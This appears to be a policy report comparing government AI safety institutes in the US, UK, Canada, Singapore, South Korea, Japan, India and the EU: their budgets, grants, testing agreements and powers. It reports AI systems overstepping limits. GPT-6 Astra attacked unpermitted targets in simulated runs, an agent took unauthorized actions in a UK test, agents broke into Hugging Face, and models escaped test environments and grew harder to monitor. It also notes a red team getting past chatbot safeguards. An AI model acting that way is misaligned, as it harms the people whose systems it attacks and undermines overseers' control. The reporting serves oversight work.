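Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which was only a discussion draft in July. It would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would also license private organizations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

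Licensing would fix one of the accord's weaknesses, because a company could no longer hire an auditor that the government considered incompetent or too close to the company. The company would still choose and presumably pay the auditor, so some pressure to be lenient would remain. The draft's main political problem was a provision overriding state AI laws, which most Democrats thought too broad. Transformer considered the bill very unlikely to pass in the current Congress, although lawmakers might revive parts of it after the November elections. The bill does not seem to have advanced by December.

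The smaller act would require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed sending it to the Energy, State or War Department instead. They worry that the Commerce Department's task of promoting economic growth will sometimes conflict with careful testing. The Energy Department already has weapons laboratories and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. But a department used to handling nuclear secrets may be even less willing to publish, and moving would take time that a small office could spend on tests. Transformer did not expect a move soon.

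The senators who wrote in August also wanted a law that would set public rules for restricting a model and give companies a way to respond. Such a law would address a problem that a larger budget can't solve. Even if the center had tested Fable 5 perfectly in June, the officials who imposed the export controls would not have had to follow its findings or explain why they hadn't.

### The Super Intelligence Force

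Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and Wiles. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four runs the center, the Commerce Department or NIST.

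The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Much of the center's work covers the same subjects. The Force could recommend expanding the center or moving more of the center's work to the security agencies.

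Its deadline is early February 2027 at the earliest, and it does not seem to have published a recommendation on the center by December. When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House replied that Trump had formally established the Force and had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. Sacks, who had warned against overzealous testing, is a member of that council.

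## How the United Kingdom's institute works with partners

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests much the same things as the US center and has no more power to demand a model. But it has several times as much money, pays many outside researchers, and publishes more of what it finds.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the speed of AI's progress surprised even the company heads. That year his government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

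At first the taskforce had money but few testers, so it brought in outside evaluators. They included ARC Evals (later METR), the security firm Trail of Bits, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. The taskforce chose each for its knowledge of a particular risk. NIST began recruiting for its consortium that same autumn, but it invited any organization with relevant skills and paid none of them. The British approach suited a government about to host a summit on AI safety, though it gave organizations outside a small group little chance to take part.

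### The budget and the staff

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the US center's $10 million was about an eighth of the British budget, which is roughly right, though the share is closer to a ninth. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million in October, and at that rate £66 million is about $89 million.

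The AP may have started from a different figure. UK AISI got £240 million in the government's 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spread evenly over four years, that is £60 million (about $80 million) a year, eight times the US figure. The gap narrows if the US figure includes a federal loan, which Transformer estimates raised the US center's resources to about $15 million in 2026.

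The New York Times reported a much larger figure for British funding, £360 million. That seems to be the total the government has committed, so it isn't comparable to one year of American funding.

The difference will probably grow. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say what period the money covers. The institute also shares public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion with other researchers, and its priority access helps when a test needs thousands of runs.

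UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty", the phrase President Trump's science adviser used for the recruits he wanted at the US center.

Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute advertises such backgrounds as a strength. By contrast, Collin Burns reportedly lost his job as director of the institute's US counterpart within days because he had worked for Anthropic.

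The British institute still has to deal with conflicts of interest. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion, so he gave up a great deal of money by selling.

### Grants for outside researchers

UK AISI has three main grant programs. All three accept applications from researchers, which makes the selection more open than the taskforce's choice of evaluators in 2023.

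| Program | Total | Size of each grant | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI safety grants | About £4 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 projects |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Up to £200,000 | No public list found |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 60 projects |

The systemic safety grants, which the government first announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, pay for research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. Testing a single model can miss the risks of such widespread use. If 40 banks used the same well-behaved model to manage their investments, for example, it might advise all of them to sell on the same morning. The 20 awards in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* were seed grants to start projects. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic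 Safety Projects*, put the total at about £4 million. Twenty grants of the maximum size would add up to that amount, so the true sum may be a little lower.

The Challenge Fund is closer to the institute's own testing. It supports research on protecting critical systems and preventing the misuse of AI, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It could fund 25 projects at the maximum grant, or more if grants are smaller. The institute does not seem to have published a summary of results from either program, so it is hard to judge what the roughly £9 million has achieved.

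The Alignment Project, which the government launched in July 2025, is much larger. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check every step. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). In February 2026 it announced its first 60 grants, which averaged around £450,000 and went to teams in eight countries. About one applicant in 13 succeeded. The funded research included work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

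One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a "Scientist AI". Its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sits on UK AISI's advisory board. LawZero is an obvious candidate for such a grant and may well have won it on merit, but the institute should say whether Bengio had any part in the decision.

The grants are too recent to have produced much. GovConExec reported that the government expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), now describes a similar program that year as unlikely. AISI still plans other academic grants.

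### Who adds money and computing power

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project but doesn't pay for all of it. The other funders are:

- **Other governments:** the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organization CIFAR, which runs a program for it, and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- **Foundations and private funds:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.
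- **British research agencies:** UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

The Alignment Project's list of funders does not show how much each one gives. Some pay for grants, while others offer cloud computing or invest in start-ups that work on alignment. The project offered up to £5 million in computing credits at its launch, according to DIGIT. Amazon probably supplied them, because it was the only big cloud provider among the original funders listed in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Microsoft and OpenAI joined later.

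A foreign government can join without losing control of its money, as Canada did. Four Canadian researchers won grants, and the Canadian institute's research program funded the two at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026). This let Canada use a large international competition to find good proposals at home.

The companies' contributions to the Alignment Project are more awkward because UK AISI tests their models. The money supports outside researchers and does not pay the testers' salaries, but a developer could still hope for goodwill or steer the fund toward research it finds useful. The US National Science Foundation dealt with this problem in 2023 by barring its private donor's employees from every proposal. It is unclear whether the Alignment Project has a similar rule.

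ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior post at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The objection also applies to the Alignment Project, which ARIA and Anthropic both help to fund.

### Inspect, the shared testing software

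UK AISI also uses Inspect, its free software for testing language models, to work with people who have no agreement with it. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a method of scoring the answers. For example, a university that has written 100 chemistry questions could load them into Inspect, let one model answer directly and another use a calculator, and score both by the same rules.

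Anyone can read and change Inspect's code, which makes it easier for two laboratories to find out why their scores differ. The institute's staff lead the work on Inspect, and outside programmers contribute improvements. Researchers also add ready-made tests to a public collection called Inspect Evals, which UK AISI created with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Unlike members of NIST's consortium under its 2023 terms, contributors don't need to sign a research agreement or pay a fee.

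The institute began in the science department, DSIT. In its annual report, the department called its free testing software, Inspect, an "international reference point" for AI evaluations (DSIT, 2026). The department is praising its own product, but free software spreads a testing method more widely than a report can.

The institute has since released a related tool, optstop, which helps testers decide when to stop repeating a task. If a model has failed a task 50 times in a row, another 50 attempts will probably add little. The tool ends such runs and continues those whose results are still uncertain. This saves computing power and helps when a developer gives testers only a few days.

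### What the developers have agreed to

The UK government has memorandums with Anthropic (signed in February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that in May 2026 Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI on testing and evaluation, on the same day as its agreement with the US center.

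The agreements cover more than testing. When the institute took its current name in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke first about how Claude could improve Britain's public services and then promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. A government that hopes to use a company's product may find it harder to criticize that product's safeguards. HM Treasury's October package increased the government's dependence on these companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but the credits are worth about three times the institute's annual budget.

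All four companies take part in the testing voluntarily. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, called it "voluntary collaboration" in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). A developer can therefore decide whether to offer a model, how early, for how long and with which safeguards removed, and it can ignore the findings.

The institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before release, as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies also gave it internal documents and versions of their models with reduced safeguards in 2025.

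It is less clear how much the institute learns about training. UK AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches", whereas The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be right if companies explain how they build their safeguards but keep the rest of the training secret. That secrecy would make it harder to find out why a model misbehaves.

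The government reports the results only in general terms. Ministers have told Parliament that the institute found many vulnerabilities and that its findings led to changes before release. But when an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models in time, Narayan refused to give a "running commentary" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

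Even the total number of models tested is vague. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, and DSIT's annual report gave nearly the same number for the year to March 2026. These figures can't be compared with the US center's count of evaluations, because one model can go through several evaluations.

### What the access produced in 2026

UK AISI's tests of three American models in 2026 are good evidence of what early access can yield.

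The first was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. One of its tests is the 32-step network attack that it later used on Kimi K3. A model has to work out for itself how to get from one step to the next, so the test measures persistence and planning as well as knowledge of individual flaws.

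The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* reports that Mythos Preview was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model the institute had assessed before. The institute also estimated that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The new rate would mean eightfold growth in a year, rather than almost threefold. Such figures depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, but the trend was clear enough for ministers to warn companies about Mythos Preview, even though few companies could use it.

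OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. This suggested that leading models in general were becoming more capable, and that the earlier result was not peculiar to Anthropic's model. The institute also tests whether models will refuse to help attackers. In the spring its red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

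The third evaluation, published on September 28, examined what GPT-6 Astra did without being asked. Testers ran a pre-release version in a simulated environment with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. They gave it tasks with a list of permitted targets, then recorded whether it attacked anything else. They were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

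A simulation can't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, especially with the filters on. But comparing the two models is useful, because Astra went beyond its instructions more than four times as often as the other model. Outsiders could not have run this test without OpenAI's help.

Testing such models is also risky for the institute. During one of its routine hacking tests, UK AISI found an agent doing things the institute had not authorized. It published an incident report, and on October 1 it described changes to the security of its tests and the work still to do, according to its list of posts. The institute deserves credit for reporting the incident, because a tester that expects developers to admit their mistakes should also admit its own.

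### An interruption from Washington

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organizations did get access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organization outside the United States.

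The reason became clearer three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The models launched that week were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An unnamed senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

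The US government had a sensible reason to see the model first, because a model that can break into computers might find holes in American networks that the networks' owners would want to repair. This justifies delaying allies' access by some weeks, but not blocking it permanently. The reason is also weaker if the model goes on sale before allies have seen it, because their banks and hospitals then face the same risk without the warning.

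De Zoete replied to the committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented big jumps in ability. UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month supported his claim. But Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models, and only Anthropic's approved partners could use it, so the institute could not simply test it after the launch, as it could with a public model.

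By October 12 the White House had restored the UK institute's access to new AI models. Narayan had lobbied for this, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported his announcement that the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption had lasted about six weeks, and neither government seems to have published terms that would prevent another one.

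### The missing law and other criticism

The British government had planned to make the testing compulsory. In early 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would require leading developers to submit models before release and that he didn't expect Trump to object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. That July another minister, Feryal Clark, still promised AI legislation. As of October 2026, developers did not have to submit their models.

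In August 2025, 63 parliamentarians signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which urged Google DeepMind to keep its safety promises. One signatory, Baroness Kidron, wanted the public to know when testing took place and who did it. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary" and to consider rules on reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, found no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers in the plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also warned that any reporting rule might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as hospitals, and not to AI companies.

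Ministers argue that cooperation works. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access". The argument is partly right, since a company gets more from skilled testers who help it fix problems than from inspectors who only check paperwork. But the institute was just as skilled in September as in August, and it still lost access. A British law might not have helped much either. It could have kept an untested model off the British market, but it could hardly have forced an American company to defy the White House.

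Because access is voluntary, the developer also decides how long each test lasts. The institute had only "a limited period" with each model in the joint tests of 2024. Its Mythos findings came out quickly in 2026, though Anthropic may have given it the model well before the announcement. A few days are enough to run existing tests many times, but not to design a new test for an unexpected ability. The institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards for months in 2025, but OpenAI chose to allow that longer access too.

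The institute also publishes some of its research but keeps much of it private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but the institute's slowness with Parliament is harder to defend. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a Commons committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request, then proposed a date when members would be away. De Zoete wrote to the committee that month.

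In July 2026 the government was moving science and technology policy into a new business department, which may have added to the strain. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the move to take a year, which he said was equivalent to three generations of frontier models. He wanted an assurance that UK AISI would not lose momentum.

### The two bodies compared

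| | US center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | £66 million (about $89 million), before the additional £120 million |
| How it finds partners | Individual agreements, with NIST's consortium open to applicants | Selected evaluators in 2023, then mostly open grant competitions |
| Who pays outside researchers | Mostly other parts of NIST and the National Science Foundation | UK AISI, with companies, foundations and other governments |
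| Access to closed models | Voluntary, with agreements covering five developers | Voluntary, with agreements covering at least four developers |
| Assessments published since June 2026 | A few, all of Chinese models | American and Chinese models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Money explains part of the difference. A university could apply to UK AISI for up to £1 million for alignment research, more than a tenth of the US center's regular annual budget. In the United States, the university would usually have to seek such a grant outside the center. The British program also chose its projects on a larger scale and involved more countries than any program the center has run.

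The US center stopped publishing most of its assessments because White House officials reportedly told it to. Money doesn't explain why it publishes less than UK AISI, since it had already written detailed reports on DeepSeek with its small budget. British ministers have let UK AISI publish embarrassing results about American companies, even though they hope those companies will invest in Britain and supply its public services. The British institute is now more useful to a university or business that wants to know how a new American model behaves.

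The US center's main advantage is that it is part of the US government, which can draw on American weapons laboratories and the NSA. In September, that government decided whether British testers would see American models. A developer that refuses the center also has to consider what the rest of the government might do. UK AISI has no comparable threat behind it, so it has to offer developers something they want, such as months of skilled work on their safeguards.

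## Partner arrangements in other countries and the international network

Britain and the United States test AI models mainly with their own government staff, while several other countries have given outsiders a larger share of the work. Canada relies on a research organization, Singapore on a university, and South Korea on a public laboratory and a group of companies associated with it. Unlike the institutes in these countries, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and fine its developer.

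### Canada funds research through CIFAR

The Canadian government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. It gave much of the institute's research to CIFAR, a national organization that funds scientists at universities. CIFAR works with the country's three national AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The federal government pays for the C$27 million program (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

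CIFAR chooses projects through calls for proposals, so researchers apply to CIFAR rather than a ministry. CIFAR (2025) describes the program as a core part of the government's institute but says it leads the research "independently". A Canadian minister therefore has less direct control over this work than the US Commerce secretary over the US center.

Most of the grants are small. The first ten, announced in June 2025, were worth $100,000 each for one year, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. That November, CIFAR started two larger research networks with $700,000 each. One studies how to reduce AI systems' bias against speakers of some dialects, and the other how to protect courts from AI-generated evidence, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. In March 2026, eight projects led by researchers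 in the social sciences and humanities shared just over $1 million, as Davidson (2026) reported in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

CIFAR also joined the British-led Alignment Project. It gave four Canadian teams $165,000 each for a year, with computing power and a possible second year (CIFAR 2026). This widened the program's scope, because alignment research deals partly with the possibility that far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival. The program's directors had said at the start that they would concentrate on known and emerging risks, and not on that possibility.

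Together these 24 projects account for a little over $4 million, about 15% of the program's money. CIFAR has plenty left for later rounds, but the program was more than a year old by then, so it has been spending slowly.

The Canadian institute's finished work includes a 2026 paper on what evaluators should tell the public. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the paper recommends explaining a test's purpose and method as fully as possible but withholding dangerous details, such as jailbreaks and questions about weapons. The US center and UK AISI came close to this standard in their report on Kimi K3.

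### Singapore put its institute in a university

Singapore's government made an existing university center its AI safety institute. In June 2022 its digital agency, IMDA, appointed Nanyang Technological University to set up a Digital Trust Centre, as EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* reported. In May 2024 the government designated this center as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The center remains the institute, with IMDA as its partner, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*.

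IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the center with a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars that began in October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. The grant predates the institute and also covers research on privacy and digital identity, so it is a poor measure of how much Singapore spends on AI safety.

The university provides researchers and trains new ones. The center works with other local universities and research institutes, and IMDA connects this research with government policy. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* invites foreign institutes to do joint research, share methods and train specialists.

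Universities are well suited to work on testing methods because their researchers can spend years on a problem and are used to publishing. They are less suited to testing unreleased models with classified questions. Singapore has concentrated on testing methods. Its institute led half of the network's largest joint test and wrote a 2026 paper on how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. A hospital's chatbot, for example, may combine a safe model with a search tool that shows one patient another's records.

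### South Korea's consortium

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on November 27, 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory. That day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding to work with the new institute on research, policy and evaluation. The signatories included Seoul National University and the technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao, according to The Korea Times (2024).

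Korea's group of 24 members resembles NIST's consortium but is less than a tenth of its size. It is small enough to meet in one room, and each member told the others what it could contribute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Korea AISI's *Collaboration* describes the institute's role as circulating information and helping members share staff, technology and equipment. It is not clear how the government chose the first 24.

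Korea AISI's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it supports Korean AI companies rather than regulating them. Its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* still combines the aims of evaluating risks and helping Korean companies expand abroad. These aims can conflict, since a damaging test result may drive away a company's foreign customers. The US center has the same problem because it also has a duty to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

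The South Korean government promised $1.8 million a year over four years for the institute's research on AI-generated images, sound and text. But the institute was short of staff when it opened, and Asia Business Daily linked the shortage to the institute's position within ETRI.

Its best-documented project is an AI Risk Map. From July 2025 it discussed the map's main parts with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit. A Korean delegation presented its progress in Washington that November and proposed mapping national security risks together.

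### Japan's ministries and industry groups

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute on February 14, 2024, within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. The institute is mainly a secretariat that connects other bodies. Slides from Japan AISI (2026) show that by July 2026 it linked 12 ministries and agencies with five public organizations, including the research institute RIKEN and IPA itself. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses individual projects.

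The US center also borrows experts from other agencies, through its TRAINS Taskforce, but Japan built its whole institute this way. The institute therefore does not have to hire a specialist in every subject. The arrangement probably slows its work, because a project may need the agreement of several ministries with different interests. The institute's own budget is unclear, and would in any case leave out work that the other public bodies pay for.

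Companies take part through a Business Demonstration Working Group. Some of its subgroups write guides to evaluating AI in a particular industry, and others develop methods that any industry can use, according to Japan AISI (2026). For example, a medical robot maker can explain to one subgroup what goes wrong in hospitals, while another subgroup develops a standard way to record failures.

The working group set out its plans in a Vision Paper on July 10, 2025. The paper, Japan AISI's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025), includes fairness and privacy in its definition of AI safety. NIST removed fairness from the expertise it wants in its consortium, so a company working with both bodies could end up discussing fairness only with the Japanese one. The Japanese institute also works on cross-referencing guidance from different sources,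 according to its 2025 annual report. This helps companies that would otherwise have to compare several governments' documents themselves.

### India's hub and its partner institutions

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, with the hub inside the government's IndiaAI Mission and universities, research bodies and companies as the spokes. The institute seeks research that is based on Indian data and suits the country's many languages and cultures.

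Outsiders can propose a project or apply to host a "cell" of the institute. According to IndiaAI's call for partners, cells are open to universities, public research bodies and other organizations, and the institute assigns each partner work based on its expertise and the help it offered. These tasks can change as needs change. Under a Canadian grant, by contrast, the researcher proposes the subject. It is not clear how many cells are now operating.

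The project competition is very selective. The institute started with eight projects from a first round. The second round, opened in December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals, and a committee of outside and government experts helped select five (Press Information Bureau, 2025). That is about one in 80, compared with one in 13 for Britain's Alignment Project. The five include work on bias audits and on testing how well AI systems withstand attacks or faults. They are India's clearest output so far, though selecting projects is weaker evidence of progress than completing a test.

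### The EU's contractors and scientists

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and hires outsiders to help check whether developers comply.

In 2025 the office offered six contracts worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. This is roughly what the US center receives in a year. Five of the contracts each cover one type of risk:

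- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation of people
- wider effects on society

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the weapons contract. The group has to describe how an attacker might use AI, turn those descriptions into tests, and run the tests on frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Another member, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract for similar tests from the US center. Hiring the same specialists may give the two governments more comparable results, but it also makes both dependent on the same few people, whose blind spots they could share. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* that it and its partners had won the contract on society.

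A contract gives the AI Office more control than a consortium would, because the office can specify a test, set a deadline and refuse to pay for poor work. NIST can't pay its consortium members, so it has to take whatever work they are willing to do. Britain also uses contracts to buy some help. In May 2025 its science department awarded a £720,000 contract for finding and recruiting the experts behind the International AI Safety Report, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025).

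The office can also turn to a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The office's Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Independent scientists have no comparable legal role in the US center's work.

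### The code of practice

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. For example, it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but does not specify exactly how. The EU published a code of practice on July 10, 2025 to fill in the details. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, civil society and others, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

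The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the signatories.

Developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Following the code gives them a recognized way to show that they comply, and those that don't follow it have to show this by other means. No comparable law backs NIST's guidance, so a company that ignores it doesn't have to show compliance some other way.

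### What the EU can now demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can ask a developer for documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Two weeks before its powers began, the Commission adopted detailed rules for carrying out evaluations, including access through APIs, which let one program send requests to another. Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) dates the rules to July 20.

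If the office suspects that a company understated a model's hacking ability, it can first ask for the company's test results. If these are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, then order better safeguards and fine the company if it refuses. The US center could ask for the same results and access, but the company could refuse either request.

### Compulsory access and the US agreements

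The EU's powers are strongest when a developer does not want to cooperate. They also make promises easier to keep, because the EU office doesn't need a company's goodwill to keep access to its models. A US official who publishes an embarrassing finding may worry that the developer will withhold its next model.

The American agreements have the advantage of giving the center models before release, often with reduced safeguards, while the EU's rules apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market. The office would probably have no authority over a developer that offered a new model only to American partners, at least until the developer launched the model in Europe. Models on the market before August 2025 also have a transition period, so a model's release date affects which duties already apply.

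Compulsory access can also be shallower than the access OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025. A law that makes a company open an API and answer questions can't easily make its engineers volunteer the weakness they are most worried about. A legal right to test is also of little use without people who know how. The Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests in September 2026, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

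The two approaches can work together, because a developer that knows the office could demand access has a good reason to offer it first on friendlier terms. But the White House's temporary block on British access in September shows a further difficulty. If Washington asked an American company to withhold a model that Brussels had the right to test, the company would have to defy one of them.

### How the EU has used its powers

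By early December 2026 the Commission had sent requests for information, but there seems to be no record of a fine, a withdrawal or a compulsory model evaluation.

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24. August 24 is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers before the office and August 29 was a Saturday.

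The Commission sent two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission has not named, and asked about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 says all of the 30 or more replies were about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account applies that number only to the questions on training data and copyright.

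On November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

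Both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the AI Act requires. But the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the reports did not give an overall picture, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report what they don't know, which is a good argument for the office to test models itself.

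In the same month three non-profits and their supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The call for fines was premature, since the powers were less than four months old and the office was still analyzing the first replies. The case for checking claims is stronger, because the office will learn more about a model by running it than by reading a company's answers to a questionnaire.

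### The international network

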